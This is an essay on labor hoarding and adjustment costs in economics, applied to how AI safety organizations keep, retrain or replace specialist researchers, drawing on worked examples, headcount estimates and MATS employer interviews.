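# Labor hoarding and the cost of changing staff in AI safety research

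## What labor hoarding is, and how it might apply to AI safety staff

Labor hoarding is the practice of keeping more workers through a fall in demand than current output requires, because replacing them later would cost more. Suppose a machine shop pays an experienced toolmaker $6,000 a month. Orders fall, and for five months the toolmaker can do little except maintain the machines, which is worth about $2,000 a month to the shop. Keeping the toolmaker through the slump therefore costs the shop a net $20,000. Dismissing and replacing the toolmaker would cost $34,000: $4,000 in severance pay, $8,000 to find a successor when orders return, and $22,000 to train that person, including the output lost in the meantime. The owner therefore keeps the toolmaker. If the slump lasted a year, keeping the toolmaker would cost $48,000, and dismissal would be cheaper.

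Assembly Magazine, a trade journal for manufacturers, described small companies in southwestern Pennsylvania that resisted layoffs in a downturn to protect what they had spent on recruiting and training, which was a lot. Economists use the term adjustment costs for the costs of changing a workforce, such as recruiting, training and severance, as opposed to the cost of employing it. These costs depend partly on whether a dismissed worker is still available when business picks up. If so, the firm can call that person back. If not, as *Response to recession* (1981) pointed out in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, the firm has to recruit, select and train someone new.

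AI safety organizations, which try to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, seem to face a similar choice. Suppose one employs specialist researchers and concludes that work on legislation or public understanding now matters more than their research. It can keep the researchers, retrain them, or replace them with people who have other skills. Labor hoarding might explain why such an organization would change its staff slowly. It might also justify changing slowly, but the explanation can be correct even when the slow change isn't justified.

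### The puzzle of output per worker

The modern idea dates from the early 1960s, when economists needed it to explain a fact that did not fit their theory. In the short run, a firm's buildings and machines are fixed, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Under this theory, a firm that loses orders should dismiss workers to match its lower output. Each remaining worker then has more equipment, so output per worker should rise in a downturn and fall in a boom.

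Most economists of the early twentieth century expected the same pattern for more practical reasons. *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle, 2014) traces these reasons to Wesley Mitchell, who argued in 1913 that employers dismiss their least efficient workers first, that overtime in good years tires people out, and that workers slow down when they do not fear for their jobs. There was some evidence for this. Paul Douglas reported in 1922 that Chicago bricklayers laid 1,500 to 1,600 bricks a day in 1914–16 and only 700 to 800 in 1918–20, and that output per worker in Akron's tire factories doubled between the start of 1920 and the middle of the 1921 recession.

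Thor Hultgren, who worked with Mitchell at the National Bureau of Economic Research, found the opposite. He began with the railroads, where from 1921 onward traffic per hour of labor rose in every expansion and fell in every contraction. He extended the analysis to many industries in a 1960 book. For each industry, he identified the months when output peaked and bottomed out, then compared output per hour of labor at those points. It rose in 83 of 90 expansions and fell in 70 of 99 contractions. Edwin Kuh reached the same conclusion at about the same time, using national accounts for 1947–57 and a different statistical method.

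The pattern is weaker in contractions (71 percent of cases) than in expansions (92 percent), although hoarding should be easiest to see in contractions. Hultgren also noted that the pattern tended to break down in the last months of an expansion. We would expect this if firms begin a recovery by giving existing staff more work and start hiring in earnest only when those staff have no slack left. The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann had described the recovery of the 1930s this way in 1936.

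Still, Hultgren's counts do not show why productivity moved as it did. A plant may be inefficient below the rate it was designed for. Some staff are also overhead, since a factory needs a night watchman whether it makes a hundred units or a thousand. Robert Solow, who named the labor hoarding mechanism in a 1964 address, thought that the overhead and hoarding explanations "blend into one another", because the qualities that make a worker costly to replace also make an employer treat that worker as permanent.

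The practice was much older than the puzzle. In 1923, J. M. Clark wrote about firms that keep a nucleus of their workforce through a depression to avoid the cost of building it up again. During the Second World War, officials in the United States and Britain used the phrase "labor hoarding" to criticize manufacturers who took on more people than they needed, to prepare for future orders and high turnover, while other war plants were short of workers. The earliest full statement of the modern idea that Biddle could find is a 1962 paper by Arthur Okun, who suggested that it can be profitable for a firm to "stockpile underemployed labor" rather than risk having to hire untrained people later.

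### Labor as a quasi-fixed factor

Walter Oi presented one of the two formal models behind labor hoarding in his doctoral dissertation and then in a 1962 article. He started from the premise that labor is a quasi-fixed factor, an input whose cost the firm pays partly once, at hiring, and partly over time as wages. *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (Glasner 2016) quotes the passage in which Oi divides the one-time cost into hiring costs and training costs. Hiring costs, such as advertising a post and processing the paperwork, don't make the worker more productive. Training costs are an investment in the worker's productivity, and they include the time of the experienced colleagues who teach.

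The model is simple, and Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, restates it in one line. Let *V* be the value of what a worker adds to output each month, *W* the wage, and *F* the one-time cost of hiring and training. A firm that expects the worker to stay for *T* months, and faces a monthly interest rate *r*, will in equilibrium hire up to the point where

*V* = *W* + *q*, with *q* = *F* / [1/(1 + *r*) + 1/(1 + *r*)² + … + 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*].

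Here *q* is the monthly instalment that would repay *F*, with interest, over the worker's expected stay. For the toolmaker, *F* is $30,000 (search plus training). If toolmakers typically stay five years, *q* is $500, ignoring interest. The shop will hire a toolmaker only if the work is worth at least $6,500 a month. Once the shop has spent the $30,000, it cannot get the money back, so the toolmaker is worth keeping as long as the work brings in more than the $6,000 wage. The value of the work can fall by nearly 8 percent before the job is at risk. Oi called this proportion, *q*/(*W* + *q*), the degree of fixity. It is higher for workers who cost more to find and train, relative to their pay.

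The owner keeps the idle toolmaker, whose work in the slump is worth $2,000 instead of $6,000, because orders will probably return and the shop would then have to spend the $30,000 again. The money already spent would not be enough reason to keep that worker. Employers therefore have two reasons to keep staff in a slump, and the difference between them matters for AI safety. Past spending on a worker opens a gap between the value of the work and the wage, which protects the job from a modest fall in demand even if the fall is permanent. The prospect of having to spend the money again can protect a worker who has almost nothing to do, but only if the employer expects a recovery.

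Oi tested his account using wages and employment in four industries in 1928 and 1931, before and after the crash. Figures from the manufacturer International Harvester indicated that better-paid classes of workers also cost more to hire and train, so he used the wage as a proxy for the degree of fixity. Employment generally fell less in high-wage occupations than in low-wage ones, as the theory implied. The test is rough because highly paid workers may also be harder to do without for reasons unrelated to the cost of replacing them.

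### How much labor firms hoard

None of this measured hoarding directly, but Jon Fay and James Medoff tried to by asking the managers who made the decisions. *Excess Labor and the Business Cycle* (Fair 1984) describes their sample as 168 American manufacturing plants, surveyed in August 1981 and April 1982, with a follow-up in December 1982. They asked each manager about the plant's most recent trough, the quarter in which shipments were furthest below normal. They asked how far the blue-collar hours the plant paid for had fallen below their usual level in that quarter, and how far they would have fallen if the plant had cut back to the minimum technically necessary for its output. The difference between the two answers is excess labor.

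At the trough of a downturn, the typical plant paid for about 8 percent more blue-collar labor than production required. About half of that went into other useful tasks, which left 4 percent hoarded in the version that Fay and Medoff published in 1985. The figure was 5 percent in the 1983 draft that Fair used.

Fair checked the result against figures for the whole American private sector. He assumed that firms had no spare labor in the quarters when output per paid hour reached a peak, drew straight lines between the peaks, and counted any shortfall below the lines as excess hours. On this measure, excess hours reached 4.5 percent at the end of 1980 and 5.5 percent at the start of 1982. He considered this close enough to 8 percent, because manufacturing has deeper slumps than the rest of the economy, and wrote that few hypotheses in macroeconomics had received such strong confirmation from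 detailed data. That seems somewhat generous, because his method treats every shortfall as surplus labor, whatever its cause. It can confirm the size of the shortfall but not the motive behind it. The managers' answers are better evidence that firms knowingly kept people they did not need, although the managers answered from memory and only about blue-collar staff.

Firms do hoard labor, but the practice is modest and temporary. Truly hoarded labor came to about 4 percent of workers at the worst point of a recession. Fair estimated that firms eliminated about 14 percent of their excess workers each quarter, other things being equal, so half were gone in a little over a year.

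Labor hoarding may also have weakened. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, American firms overall cut labor by proportionately more than output fell, so productivity rose, much as the simple theory predicted. Manufacturers were an exception, and firms in other rich countries still hoarded. One explanation is that hiring had become easier in the United States, so employers had less to lose by dismissing people. Another is that different kinds of shocks now drive recessions. In 2009 economists at the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, judged that the job cuts up to then did not look like labor hoarding, but saw tentative signs that firms were trying to keep their most highly skilled workers through lower pay and longer hours. This exception fits Oi's theory. If the theory applies to AI safety at all, it should apply most strongly to people who are unusually expensive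 to replace.

### The three kinds of AI safety work

AI safety organizations do three broad kinds of work. Technical work is research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. It includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer, and evaluations, which measure whether a model can or will do something dangerous. Governance work involves researching laws, standards and agreements for AI and working with the people who make them. Communications work explains AI risk to the public, journalists and decision makers.

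All three deal with the same subject but require different skills. Someone who works on American AI policy needs to know how Congress and the federal agencies operate, and often needs to live in or near Washington. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. A researcher doesn't gain any of these by running experiments on neural networks for years. Some people have both technical and policy knowledge, and employers in governance appear to want more of them than they can find.

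The field is small. One estimate from September 2025 put it at the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work. The same researcher's estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. The non-technical total does not separate governance from communications. The closest category to communications is advocacy, whose nine organizations account for 79 of the roughly 500.

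These figures are estimates based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and a fair amount of judgment about how many people at each organization work on safety. The errors go in both directions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, is listed with 10 technical staff, but one of its members put the number at about 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them were doing relevant work. The figures omit people who do safety research at organizations that don't describe themselves as working on safety. Some of the growth since 2022 probably reflects a more thorough search.

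Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 column, reports a newer count that covers only the largest companies. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched public sources and defined safety broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts and efforts to protect users' mental health. It found 119 such people at Anthropic, compared with 40 in technical safety in the September 2025 estimate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the new figures were too low but declined to give their own. The estimate of 1,100 for the whole field is therefore best treated as rough and probably low. Even if the true number were twice as high, the field would employ fewer people than many individual manufacturers.

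### What corresponds to what

A hypothetical nonprofit has twelve staff, eight of them interpretability researchers. Its directors decide that helping legislators write good rules would now reduce risk more than another year of interpretability research, and that governance specialists should fill four of the eight research posts. A year later, all eight researchers are still there. Is the nonprofit hoarding labor?

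Much of the machine shop's situation also applies to AI safety research. The researcher, like the toolmaker, is a skilled person whom the employer could not replace quickly. The equivalent of the fall in orders is a decline in the value that the directors place on further interpretability research. Severance, search and training are costs in both cases.

The machine shop's idle hours have no direct counterpart at the nonprofit, where the eight researchers are busy and productive. By keeping them, the nonprofit gives up the difference between their work and the work that governance specialists could do for the same salaries. If Fay and Medoff had surveyed its directors, they would have found no excess labor. The machine shop can also check its reasoning against its accounts, since toolmakers make things that customers pay for. In the nonprofit, *V* is a judgment about how much a piece of research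 lowers the risk from AI, and thoughtful people differ on this by large factors. A director who says that the researchers are too valuable to lose may be making a sound calculation or may just dislike dismissing colleagues, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which.

The theory may also fit these organizations poorly because they are small. By 1983 Oi had concluded that skills specific to one employer matter only in firms with a thousand or more employees, because small firms with uncertain prospects have little reason to invest heavily in training that is useful only to them. The organizations in the September 2025 estimate average about ten staff. However, most of what an interpretability researcher knows is also useful to other AI safety organizations, so the skill is specific to the field more than to the employer. Clark argued in 1923 that a layoff costs society more than it costs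 the employer, so firms left to themselves keep too few people on in a slump. Similarly, if the nonprofit dismisses a researcher who then leaves for unrelated work, every other safety group that might have hired that person is worse off, and the nonprofit has no financial reason to take this into account. If the researcher joins another safety group instead, the field loses little.

The comparison is weakest in how demand changes. Hoarding theory concerns a temporary fall in total demand. The shop needs less of everything for a while, and later it needs the same toolmaker with the same skills. The nonprofit's budget has not fallen, and the field around it has been growing, but it now wants a different mix of skills, and that change may be permanent. Economists distinguish net adjustment, the change in total headcount, from gross adjustment, which counts every hire and departure. The directors'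 plan to replace four people involves a net adjustment of zero and a gross adjustment of eight.

Suppose the machine shop's customers had switched for good to parts that no toolmaker makes. The shop will never hire another toolmaker, so the $30,000 for a future one drops out of the calculation. The owner still has to pay severance and find and train someone who can make the new parts, and keeping the toolmaker for another year only postpones those costs. They may be large enough that the change isn't worth making, so adjustment costs can still explain a slow response, and sometimes justify one. But the owner no longer avoids buying the same skill twice, which is the saving that defines hoarding. A nonprofit that moves away from interpretability because one funder had a bad year can reasonably hope for that saving by keeping its interpretability researchers, but not if its directors have stopped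 believing that interpretability will work.

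## How hiring and dismissal costs decide when an employer acts

The owner of the machine shop knew that orders would return after five months and that replacing the toolmaker would then cost $30,000. Employers rarely know either, so they have to estimate how long a slump will last and how likely they are to need a replacement when it ends.

### The break-even slump

Let *L* be the weekly loss on a worker during a slump, which is the wage minus the value of the work. Let *S* be the number of weeks the employer expects the slump to last. Keeping the worker then costs *L* × *S*. Dismissing the worker costs *F* straight away, mainly in severance pay. It may also cost *H* later, for finding and training a successor, and *p* is the chance that the employer will have to pay this. (Oi's *F* was the cost of hiring. From here on, *H* is the cost of hiring and *F* the cost of dismissal.) The employer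 does better to keep the worker if

*L* × *S* < *F* + *p* × *H*.

Suppose a firm pays a technician $2,000 a week, but in a slump the technician's work is worth only $1,200, so the firm loses $800 a week. Dismissal would cost $4,000 and a replacement $20,000. The firm thinks the chance of needing a replacement is 80 percent rather than 100, because the work may never come back or the technician may still be free to return. The expected cost of dismissal is therefore $4,000 plus 80 percent of $20,000, for a total of $20,000. The firm would lose that much in 25 weeks, so it should keep the technician if it expects a shorter slump. If it were sure that it would never need the skill again, only the $4,000 would count, and the break-even point would be five weeks.

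A worker with little to do may also look for another job. If there is a 25 percent chance that the technician will resign just as orders return, after the firm has paid for the whole slump, keeping the technician saves the replacement cost only three times in four, and the break-even slump shortens to 20 weeks. If the resignation came halfway through the slump, the firm would stop losing $800 a week from then on, and the break-even would be about 23 weeks.

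The example leaves out interest, which matters little over 25 weeks. It also leaves out that the firm and the technician could agree on shorter hours or lower pay, and that a dismissal may make colleagues less willing to stay. Most importantly, the firm in the example decides only once, on the first day of the slump, while in practice it can decide again every week.

A firm that has kept the technician for 24 weeks has lost $19,200 and can't recover it, so that loss shouldn't affect whether it keeps the technician longer. The firm should compare the 25 weeks with how much longer it expects the slump to last. If the slump has the same chance of ending every week, that expected time never changes, and a firm that was right to keep the technician in the first week is still right in the fiftieth. Dismissing the technician then makes sense only if the firm has learned something new, for example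 that the customers have gone elsewhere.

### Hiring and dismissal thresholds

An employer who decides every week needs a rule for both hiring and dismissal. Let *J* be the expected value to the firm of one more worker, which is what the worker will produce minus wages over the time they are likely to stay, with later amounts discounted for interest. Hiring someone gains the firm *J* and costs it *H*, so it should hire when *J* is greater than *H*. Dismissing someone loses the firm *J* and costs it *F*, so it should dismiss only when *J* is below −*F*. When *J* is between −*F* and *H*, the firm should do nothing. This inaction range is $24,000 wide for the technician's employer.

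The hoarding condition is a special case of this rule. In the slump, the technician's *J* is the expected saving when orders return, *p* × *H*, minus the coming losses, *L* × *S*. It falls below −*F* exactly when *L* × *S* is greater than *F* + *p* × *H*.

The range looks narrower for lasting changes in demand. If technicians stay for 200 weeks on average, Oi's instalment on the $20,000 is $100 a week, ignoring interest, so the firm should hire another only if the work will be worth at least $2,100 a week. It should dismiss one if the value of the work falls permanently below $1,980. Between these two figures, the number of technicians depends on past demand, so a firm that expanded in better times will have more of them than one that never did, even if both now face the same demand.

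Uncertainty gives employers a further reason to wait. Suppose the slump is equally likely to last ten weeks or sixty, and the firm will know which after ten weeks. The expected length is 35 weeks, so under the simple condition the firm should dismiss the technician at once, at an expected cost of $20,000. But it could also wait ten weeks, at a cost of $8,000, and dismiss the technician only if the slump continues. There is a half chance that it would then have to pay the $20,000 as well, so the expected total is $18,000, which is less than the cost of dismissing the technician at once. If the firm knew that the slump would last exactly 35 weeks, it would gain nothing by waiting. The same reasoning applies to hiring, since a firm that isn't sure whether a rise in orders will last can avoid an expensive mistake by waiting.

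Samuel Bentolila and Giuseppe Bertola analyzed hiring and dismissal this way in 1990, taking wages as given. Booth, Chen and Zoega (2000), in *Hiring and Firing*, extended the approach to workers who differ in how likely they are to resign. In their model, productivity fluctuates randomly. A firm that hires someone gains that person's future output minus wages, and the option to dismiss them if things go badly. It pays the hiring cost and gives up the option of hiring later, when it would know more. They solved the model numerically for a typist, who costs one month's pay to hire and train, and a computer programmer, who costs four months' pay. Even for the typist, the firm waited to hire until productivity exceeded 1.3, on a scale where about 1.1 would cover the wage.

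A firm is usually less willing to hire someone who is likely to resign, because it may lose what it spends on training. Booth and colleagues found this for the programmer at almost every dismissal cost they tried. For the typist, the effect depended on the dismissal cost. At about two months' pay, the chance of resignation made almost no difference. Above that, the firm preferred typists who were likely to leave, because a resignation saved it the cost of a dismissal.

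Swapping the technician's two costs produces the same reversal. If dismissal costs $18,000 and the expected cost of a replacement is only $2,000, the total is still $20,000 and the break-even slump is still 25 weeks. But a 25 percent chance that the technician resigns halfway through now lengthens the break-even slump to about 28 weeks, instead of shortening it to 23 as it did before the swap.

The ratio of the two costs also affects whom the firm dismisses first. If dismissal is expensive relative to hiring, the firm first dismisses the people who would otherwise have stayed longest, whereas if hiring is the larger cost, it first dismisses those who would probably have left anyway. There is little evidence that firms prefer likely leavers. In a 1991 survey of British workplaces that Booth and colleagues cite, only 4 percent of respondents thought their staff turnover was too low, while about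 a quarter thought it was too high. The preference also disappears if firms have to pay mobile workers more. In one calculation, a wage premium of about 7 percent for someone with a 10 percent yearly chance of leaving was enough to remove it. Specialist researchers are presumably more like programmers than typists, with high hiring costs relative to dismissal costs, so an AI safety organization has less reason to keep a researcher who is likely to leave soon.

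### Gradual change and sudden jumps

The two thresholds assume that each hire or dismissal costs the same, however many the firm makes at once. But the cost per person can rise with the number of departures, since a team that copes easily with one may struggle with five. Other costs are fixed. *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996) gives the example of an economics department that pays for the same advertisements and interview rooms whether it wants one assistant professor or six. The table shows what it would cost a hypothetical firm to dismiss ten people under different assumptions.

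| Cost of dismissals | Ten at once | Two a month for five months |
|---|---|---|
| Rising: $1,000 times the square of the number who go that month | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Constant: $4,000 per person | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Fixed: $20,000 in any month with dismissals | $20,000 | $100,000 |

With rising costs, an employer starts to respond immediately but takes a long time to finish. Let *N*₀ be the present number of workers, *N*₁ the number next month, and *M* the number the firm would ideally have. Assume that being away from the ideal costs ½(*M* − *N*₁)² and that changing the number costs ½*b*(*N*₁ − *N*₀)², where *b* measures how expensive change is. The total is lowest when

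*N*₁ − *N*₀ = (*M* − *N*₀) / (1 + *b*).

The firm therefore closes the same fraction of the remaining gap every month. If *b* is 3 and the firm wants to shrink from 20 workers to 12, it goes to 18 in the first month and to an average of 16.5 in the second. A firm that looks more than one month ahead will choose a different fraction but follow the same pattern.

When hiring or dismissing staff has a fixed cost, a firm ignores small gaps between the number of staff it has and the number it wants. It acts only when the expected loss from leaving the gap exceeds the fixed cost, and then it closes the gap completely. A firm that wants to shrink can often do so by not replacing people who resign, so its workforce may fall gradually and then rise in a jump.

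For almost thirty years, economists mostly assumed, without much justification, that each additional hire or layoff costs more than the last. Hamermesh and Pfann trace the habit to a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer by Charles Holt and colleagues. Holt's group drew the costs of hiring and layoffs as roughly straight lines, then fitted a smooth curve to them as a "suitable first approximation". The curve made the equations easy to solve, and later researchers forgot that it was an approximation. Estimates based on it vary widely. Large British manufacturers appeared to close only 20 percent of the gap between actual and desired staffing in a year, while a group of American firms appeared to close nearly five-sixths.

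Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, was the first to test the assumption on individual plants. He used monthly figures for seven plants of a large American manufacturer from January 1983 to May 1987. Output fluctuated constantly, but the number of production workers stayed almost flat and then changed abruptly at about the time of the larger changes in output. When he added the seven plants together, the abrupt changes disappeared and employment seemed to follow output smoothly.

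He then compared two statistical models. In the first, a plant closes part of the gap between its actual and desired workforce each month. In the second, it keeps last month's workforce unless the gap exceeds some threshold, in which case it moves straight to the desired one. The second model fitted better in each of the six plants for which he reported results, and when he pooled the data from all seven. The pooled estimate of the threshold was about 60 percent, so demand had to change the desired workforce by more than half before the company changed the actual one. It seems to have dealt with smaller changes through overtime and harder work.

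I don't put much weight on the 60 percent figure. The estimates for individual plants ranged from under 15 percent to over 100 percent, many of the jumps were temporary layoffs, and one company owned all the plants. Hamermesh later studied airline mechanics and found a threshold of about 5 percent.

There is better evidence for the general finding that employers do not always adjust staffing smoothly and symmetrically. Hamermesh and Pfann reached this conclusion after reviewing eleven studies of individual employers, including Pennsylvania dairy farms, lumber mills and more than 3,000 Italian firms. Adding workers cost more than cutting them in Dutch and British firms, but cutting cost more in a sample of large Italian firms. The Italian result fits the dismissal costs that Booth and colleagues quote, which are nearly 16 months' salary in Italy and half a month's in Denmark.

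Small organizations need separate treatment. A nonprofit with twelve staff cannot change its headcount by less than one person, or 8 percent, so its headcount will stay flat and then jump regardless of its hiring and dismissal costs. A count of staff across the whole AI safety field would not show how those costs affect when employers act either, because the total can grow smoothly even if each organization goes for years without a change.

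### Changing how many people work there, and changing who they are

About 0.8 percent of workers in the industry of Hamermesh's plants resigned every month, so the company must have been hiring replacements continually, without waiting for a large shortage. Hamermesh concluded that the fixed cost of hiring was probably small and that the important fixed cost was tied to the size of the workforce. It was cheaper to keep a whole shift or production line intact than to run it with a few people missing.

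The distinction between net and gross adjustment therefore applies to costs too. Net adjustment costs depend only on the change in the total number of staff. For example, when a team shrinks, the remaining members must redivide the work. Gross adjustment costs come from individual people arriving and leaving, and include advertising, interviews, training, severance pay and the upkeep of a personnel office. Hamermesh and Pfann noted that researchers who studied one kind of cost had shown remarkably little awareness of the other.

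Hamermesh (1995), in *Labour Demand and the Source of Adjustment Costs*, tried to measure both gross and net adjustment costs, using monthly figures from a hospital and three manufacturing plants. He found that both affected how many people the employers took on, and argued that gross costs in particular deserved much more attention. This gap in the research is serious for AI safety. A study of net adjustment would completely miss the nonprofit's plan to replace four of its researchers, although the nonprofit would pay for every departure and arrival. It would probably have some reorganization costs too, because its research team would be half the size.

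### What it costs to hire a skilled worker

Employers' accounts are a poor measure of these costs, because much of the cost is the output lost while a new employee learns the job. The accounting studies that Hamermesh and Pfann reviewed estimated the more visible costs of replacing an average worker at up to a year's pay, and found much higher costs for skilled workers than for unskilled ones. Statistical estimates based on changes in total employment were far lower, at roughly 20 percent of a year's pay.

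Later surveys asked firms directly. In *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012) used Swiss data that covered both recruitment and the period in which a new employee adapts to the job. Hiring costs averaged 10 to 17 weeks of wages, depending on the size of the firm. The cost of each additional hire rose with the number of hires, reaching up to 24 weeks of wages. In *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, Muehlemann and Pfeifer found a lower average of a little over 8 weeks of wages, or €4,700. Costs also rose faster than hiring in Germany, by 1.3 percent for every 1 percent increase in hires.

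Most of the cost of hiring comes after the new employee has started. Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, put the average cost in Switzerland at about 16 weeks of wages. Low initial productivity and formal training accounted for 53 percent of it, informal instruction by colleagues for 26 percent, and the search for a candidate for 21 percent. An employer who counts only advertisements and interviews will therefore underestimate hiring costs by a factor of almost five.

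The technician's replacement cost of $20,000 is ten weeks' pay, the bottom of the range that Blatter and colleagues found. At 17 weeks' pay it would be $34,000, and the break-even slump would lengthen from 25 weeks to 39. The break-even length is therefore sensitive to the replacement cost, which most employers have never calculated.

Blatter and colleagues found no evidence of a fixed cost of hiring. This can be consistent with Hamermesh's findings, because they measured the cost of bringing people in, while he inferred a cost of changing the size of a workforce. An employer who wants to replace several specialists may then face opposite pressures, because hiring is cheaper one or two people at a time but reorganizing a team may be cheaper all at once.

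Employers can also avoid some of the cost of hiring from outside by training people themselves. *Hiring Costs of Skilled Workers and the Supply of Firm-Provided Training* reports that Swiss firms with higher outside hiring costs offered more training positions. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ) in those costs went with a rise of 0.7 standard deviations in the number of positions.

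### Why would a firm keep workers idle?

The hoarding condition can explain why a firm keeps a worker in a slump, but not why the worker is idle. A manufacturer could keep its staff producing and store the goods until demand returns. Storage needs little more than warehouse space, while wages are one of a firm's largest expenses. Wen (2005), in *Labor Hoarding and Inventories*, a St. Louis Fed working paper, concludes that adjustment costs alone are far from enough to explain hoarding.

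In Wen's model, a firm first decides how many people to hire, then how much to produce, and only afterwards learns what its customers want. It leaves workers idle only if two conditions hold. First, idleness must cost less than making and storing goods, after counting the production costs the firm avoids. Second, unless production takes no time, the firm must learn something about demand after hiring but before deciding how much to make. Without that information, it would hire exactly as many people as its production plan required and use them all. Wen considers the second condition reasonable and leaves the cost comparison open for others to measure.

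The argument is a good one about idleness, but it is weaker against the case for keeping people. In Wen's model, higher hiring costs still raise both the stock of goods and the number of idle workers that the firm aims to hold. Storage also makes a worker more worth keeping. If the technician can spend the slump making parts to sell later, and this raises the value of the work from $1,200 to $1,700 a week, the weekly loss falls to $300 and the break-even slump lengthens from 25 weeks to 67. The managers in Fay and Medoff's survey did something similar when they put about half of their surplus labor to other useful work. Wen's objection is much weaker where a firm cannot store what it sells, as in a hospital.

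Research is somewhere in between. An interpretability result from this year may still be useful in three years, or newer AI systems may have made it irrelevant. The nonprofit's directors would need to know how much of the value of their researchers' current work will remain when the organization wants it again.

Employers may change their staffing slowly for reasons other than high adjustment costs. Hamermesh and Pfann describe these costs as "only a modeling device" that fits the evidence well, and they consider other explanations. Employers may be acting on expectations that an outside researcher has failed to capture, although the evidence Hamermesh and Pfann had seen pointed against this. Slow adjustment of one thing can also delay another, as when a firm that reduces its staff gradually keeps their equipment longer than it otherwise would. Finally, there may be a delay between deciding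 to add something and being able to use it. American manufacturers in one survey took two years to go from the first plans for a factory to a finished building. Hamermesh and Pfann thought such delays were almost irrelevant to labor. This is reasonable for a technician whom a firm can find and train within a few months, but less so for a researcher who needs years of training.

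## Why experienced alignment researchers are slow to train and hard to replace

How long a researcher takes to train depends partly on how much of the job a newcomer can learn by reading. Alignment research, the technical work of trying to make AI systems behave as intended, is in some ways easy to enter, since much of it is free online and anyone can take a course in machine learning. But employers say they struggle to find people who can do it well without close supervision, because the papers leave out much of what such people know.

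### Knowledge that people learn from each other

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that can't be fully learned from written accounts, and people acquire it by working with those who have it.

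The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case of this in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to copy a new type of gas laser from a Canadian defense laboratory. He reported in 1974 that no laboratory had managed it from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough. For example, the wire between a capacitor and the electrodes had to be short. A physicist who followed the circuit diagram exactly could still make the wire too long and end up with a laser that didn't work. At first, even some people with working lasers did not know that the length mattered, so they could not have written it down.

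Those physicists were already experts, and someone who builds a laser can at least see whether it works. Alignment researchers often lack such a clear test. Suppose a researcher trains a simple program to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model is lying, and the program is right 95 percent of the time. The researcher may have found how the model represents lying, or the lies in the test may have been longer than the true statements and the program may have learned to detect length. Someone who has made this mistake before will check for it immediately, while a newcomer may spend two months building on the result.

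Choosing what to work on is harder still. MATS Research, which runs a training program that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, calls this skill research taste. It includes finding promising directions, scoping projects sensibly and deciding what to do first, without constant guidance. If a project takes four months, a junior researcher working alone sees the results of only three choices a year. One who works beside an experienced colleague also sees that person's choices, including ideas the colleague rejects in five minutes, which never appear in a paper.

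Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, note that techniques in the life sciences often remain partly tacit long after their discovery and spread within close research teams. If alignment is similar, the number of people the field can train depends mainly on how many experienced researchers have time to teach.

### What employers say about hiring

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of whom worked on technical AI safety. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. An organization might be able to afford more junior researchers, but each senior researcher could supervise only a few well. Employers therefore hired very selectively, and preferred people who could choose their own projects and contribute right away.

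Employers also wanted to have worked with a candidate themselves, or to hear from a trusted colleague who had, because a bad hire uses up supervision that the organization can't spare. They gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships, which are temporary research placements with a mentor, helped because the mentor could watch someone work for months. But interviewees thought three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision.

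This way of hiring makes it harder to replace someone, because in practice an employer can choose only among people who have worked with its staff or their acquaintances. It may know a dozen such people in a field where it has been active for years, and none in a field it wants to enter.

MATS had asked similar questions in 31 interviews in early 2024. The large AI companies and the smallest nonprofits mainly wanted what MATS called iterators, who can run experiments quickly within an established line of research. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater shortage of amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Few employers were looking for connectors, who open up new lines of research, partly because the founders of most small organizations were already connectors.

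By late 2025 employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. Connectors are probably the slowest to train. According to the 2024 interviews, they develop through long debate with other experienced researchers, who have little time for it. Employers' expectations changed in less than two years, which may be less time than it takes to train a connector. An organization that keeps a specialist because it expects to need the same skill again is relying on a forecast, and forecasts in this field seem to change quickly.

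The interviews are useful but limited evidence. MATS Research describes the 2025 report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't say how many interviewees made each point. MATS also has a stake in the findings, since it trains the kind of people employers say they lack. Employers who complain that nobody is good enough may be paying too little or expecting too much. Lack of supervision wasn't the only constraint on hiring. Some of the larger organizations had enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

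### Many applicants and few senior researchers

Many people want to work in AI safety, but an April 2026 review of the field's hiring concluded that senior researchers who could mentor them remained scarce. The review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, roughly three to four times the September 2025 estimate of everyone working full time on technical AI safety. Many of the programs accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and several still left places unfilled.

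The fellowships vary in length and quality, and some people may complete more than one. The acceptance rates come from a survey that its author had not yet published. The review also drew heavily on material from MATS, so its agreement with the MATS interviews is not independent confirmation. Still, there are so many fellows relative to the size of the field that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

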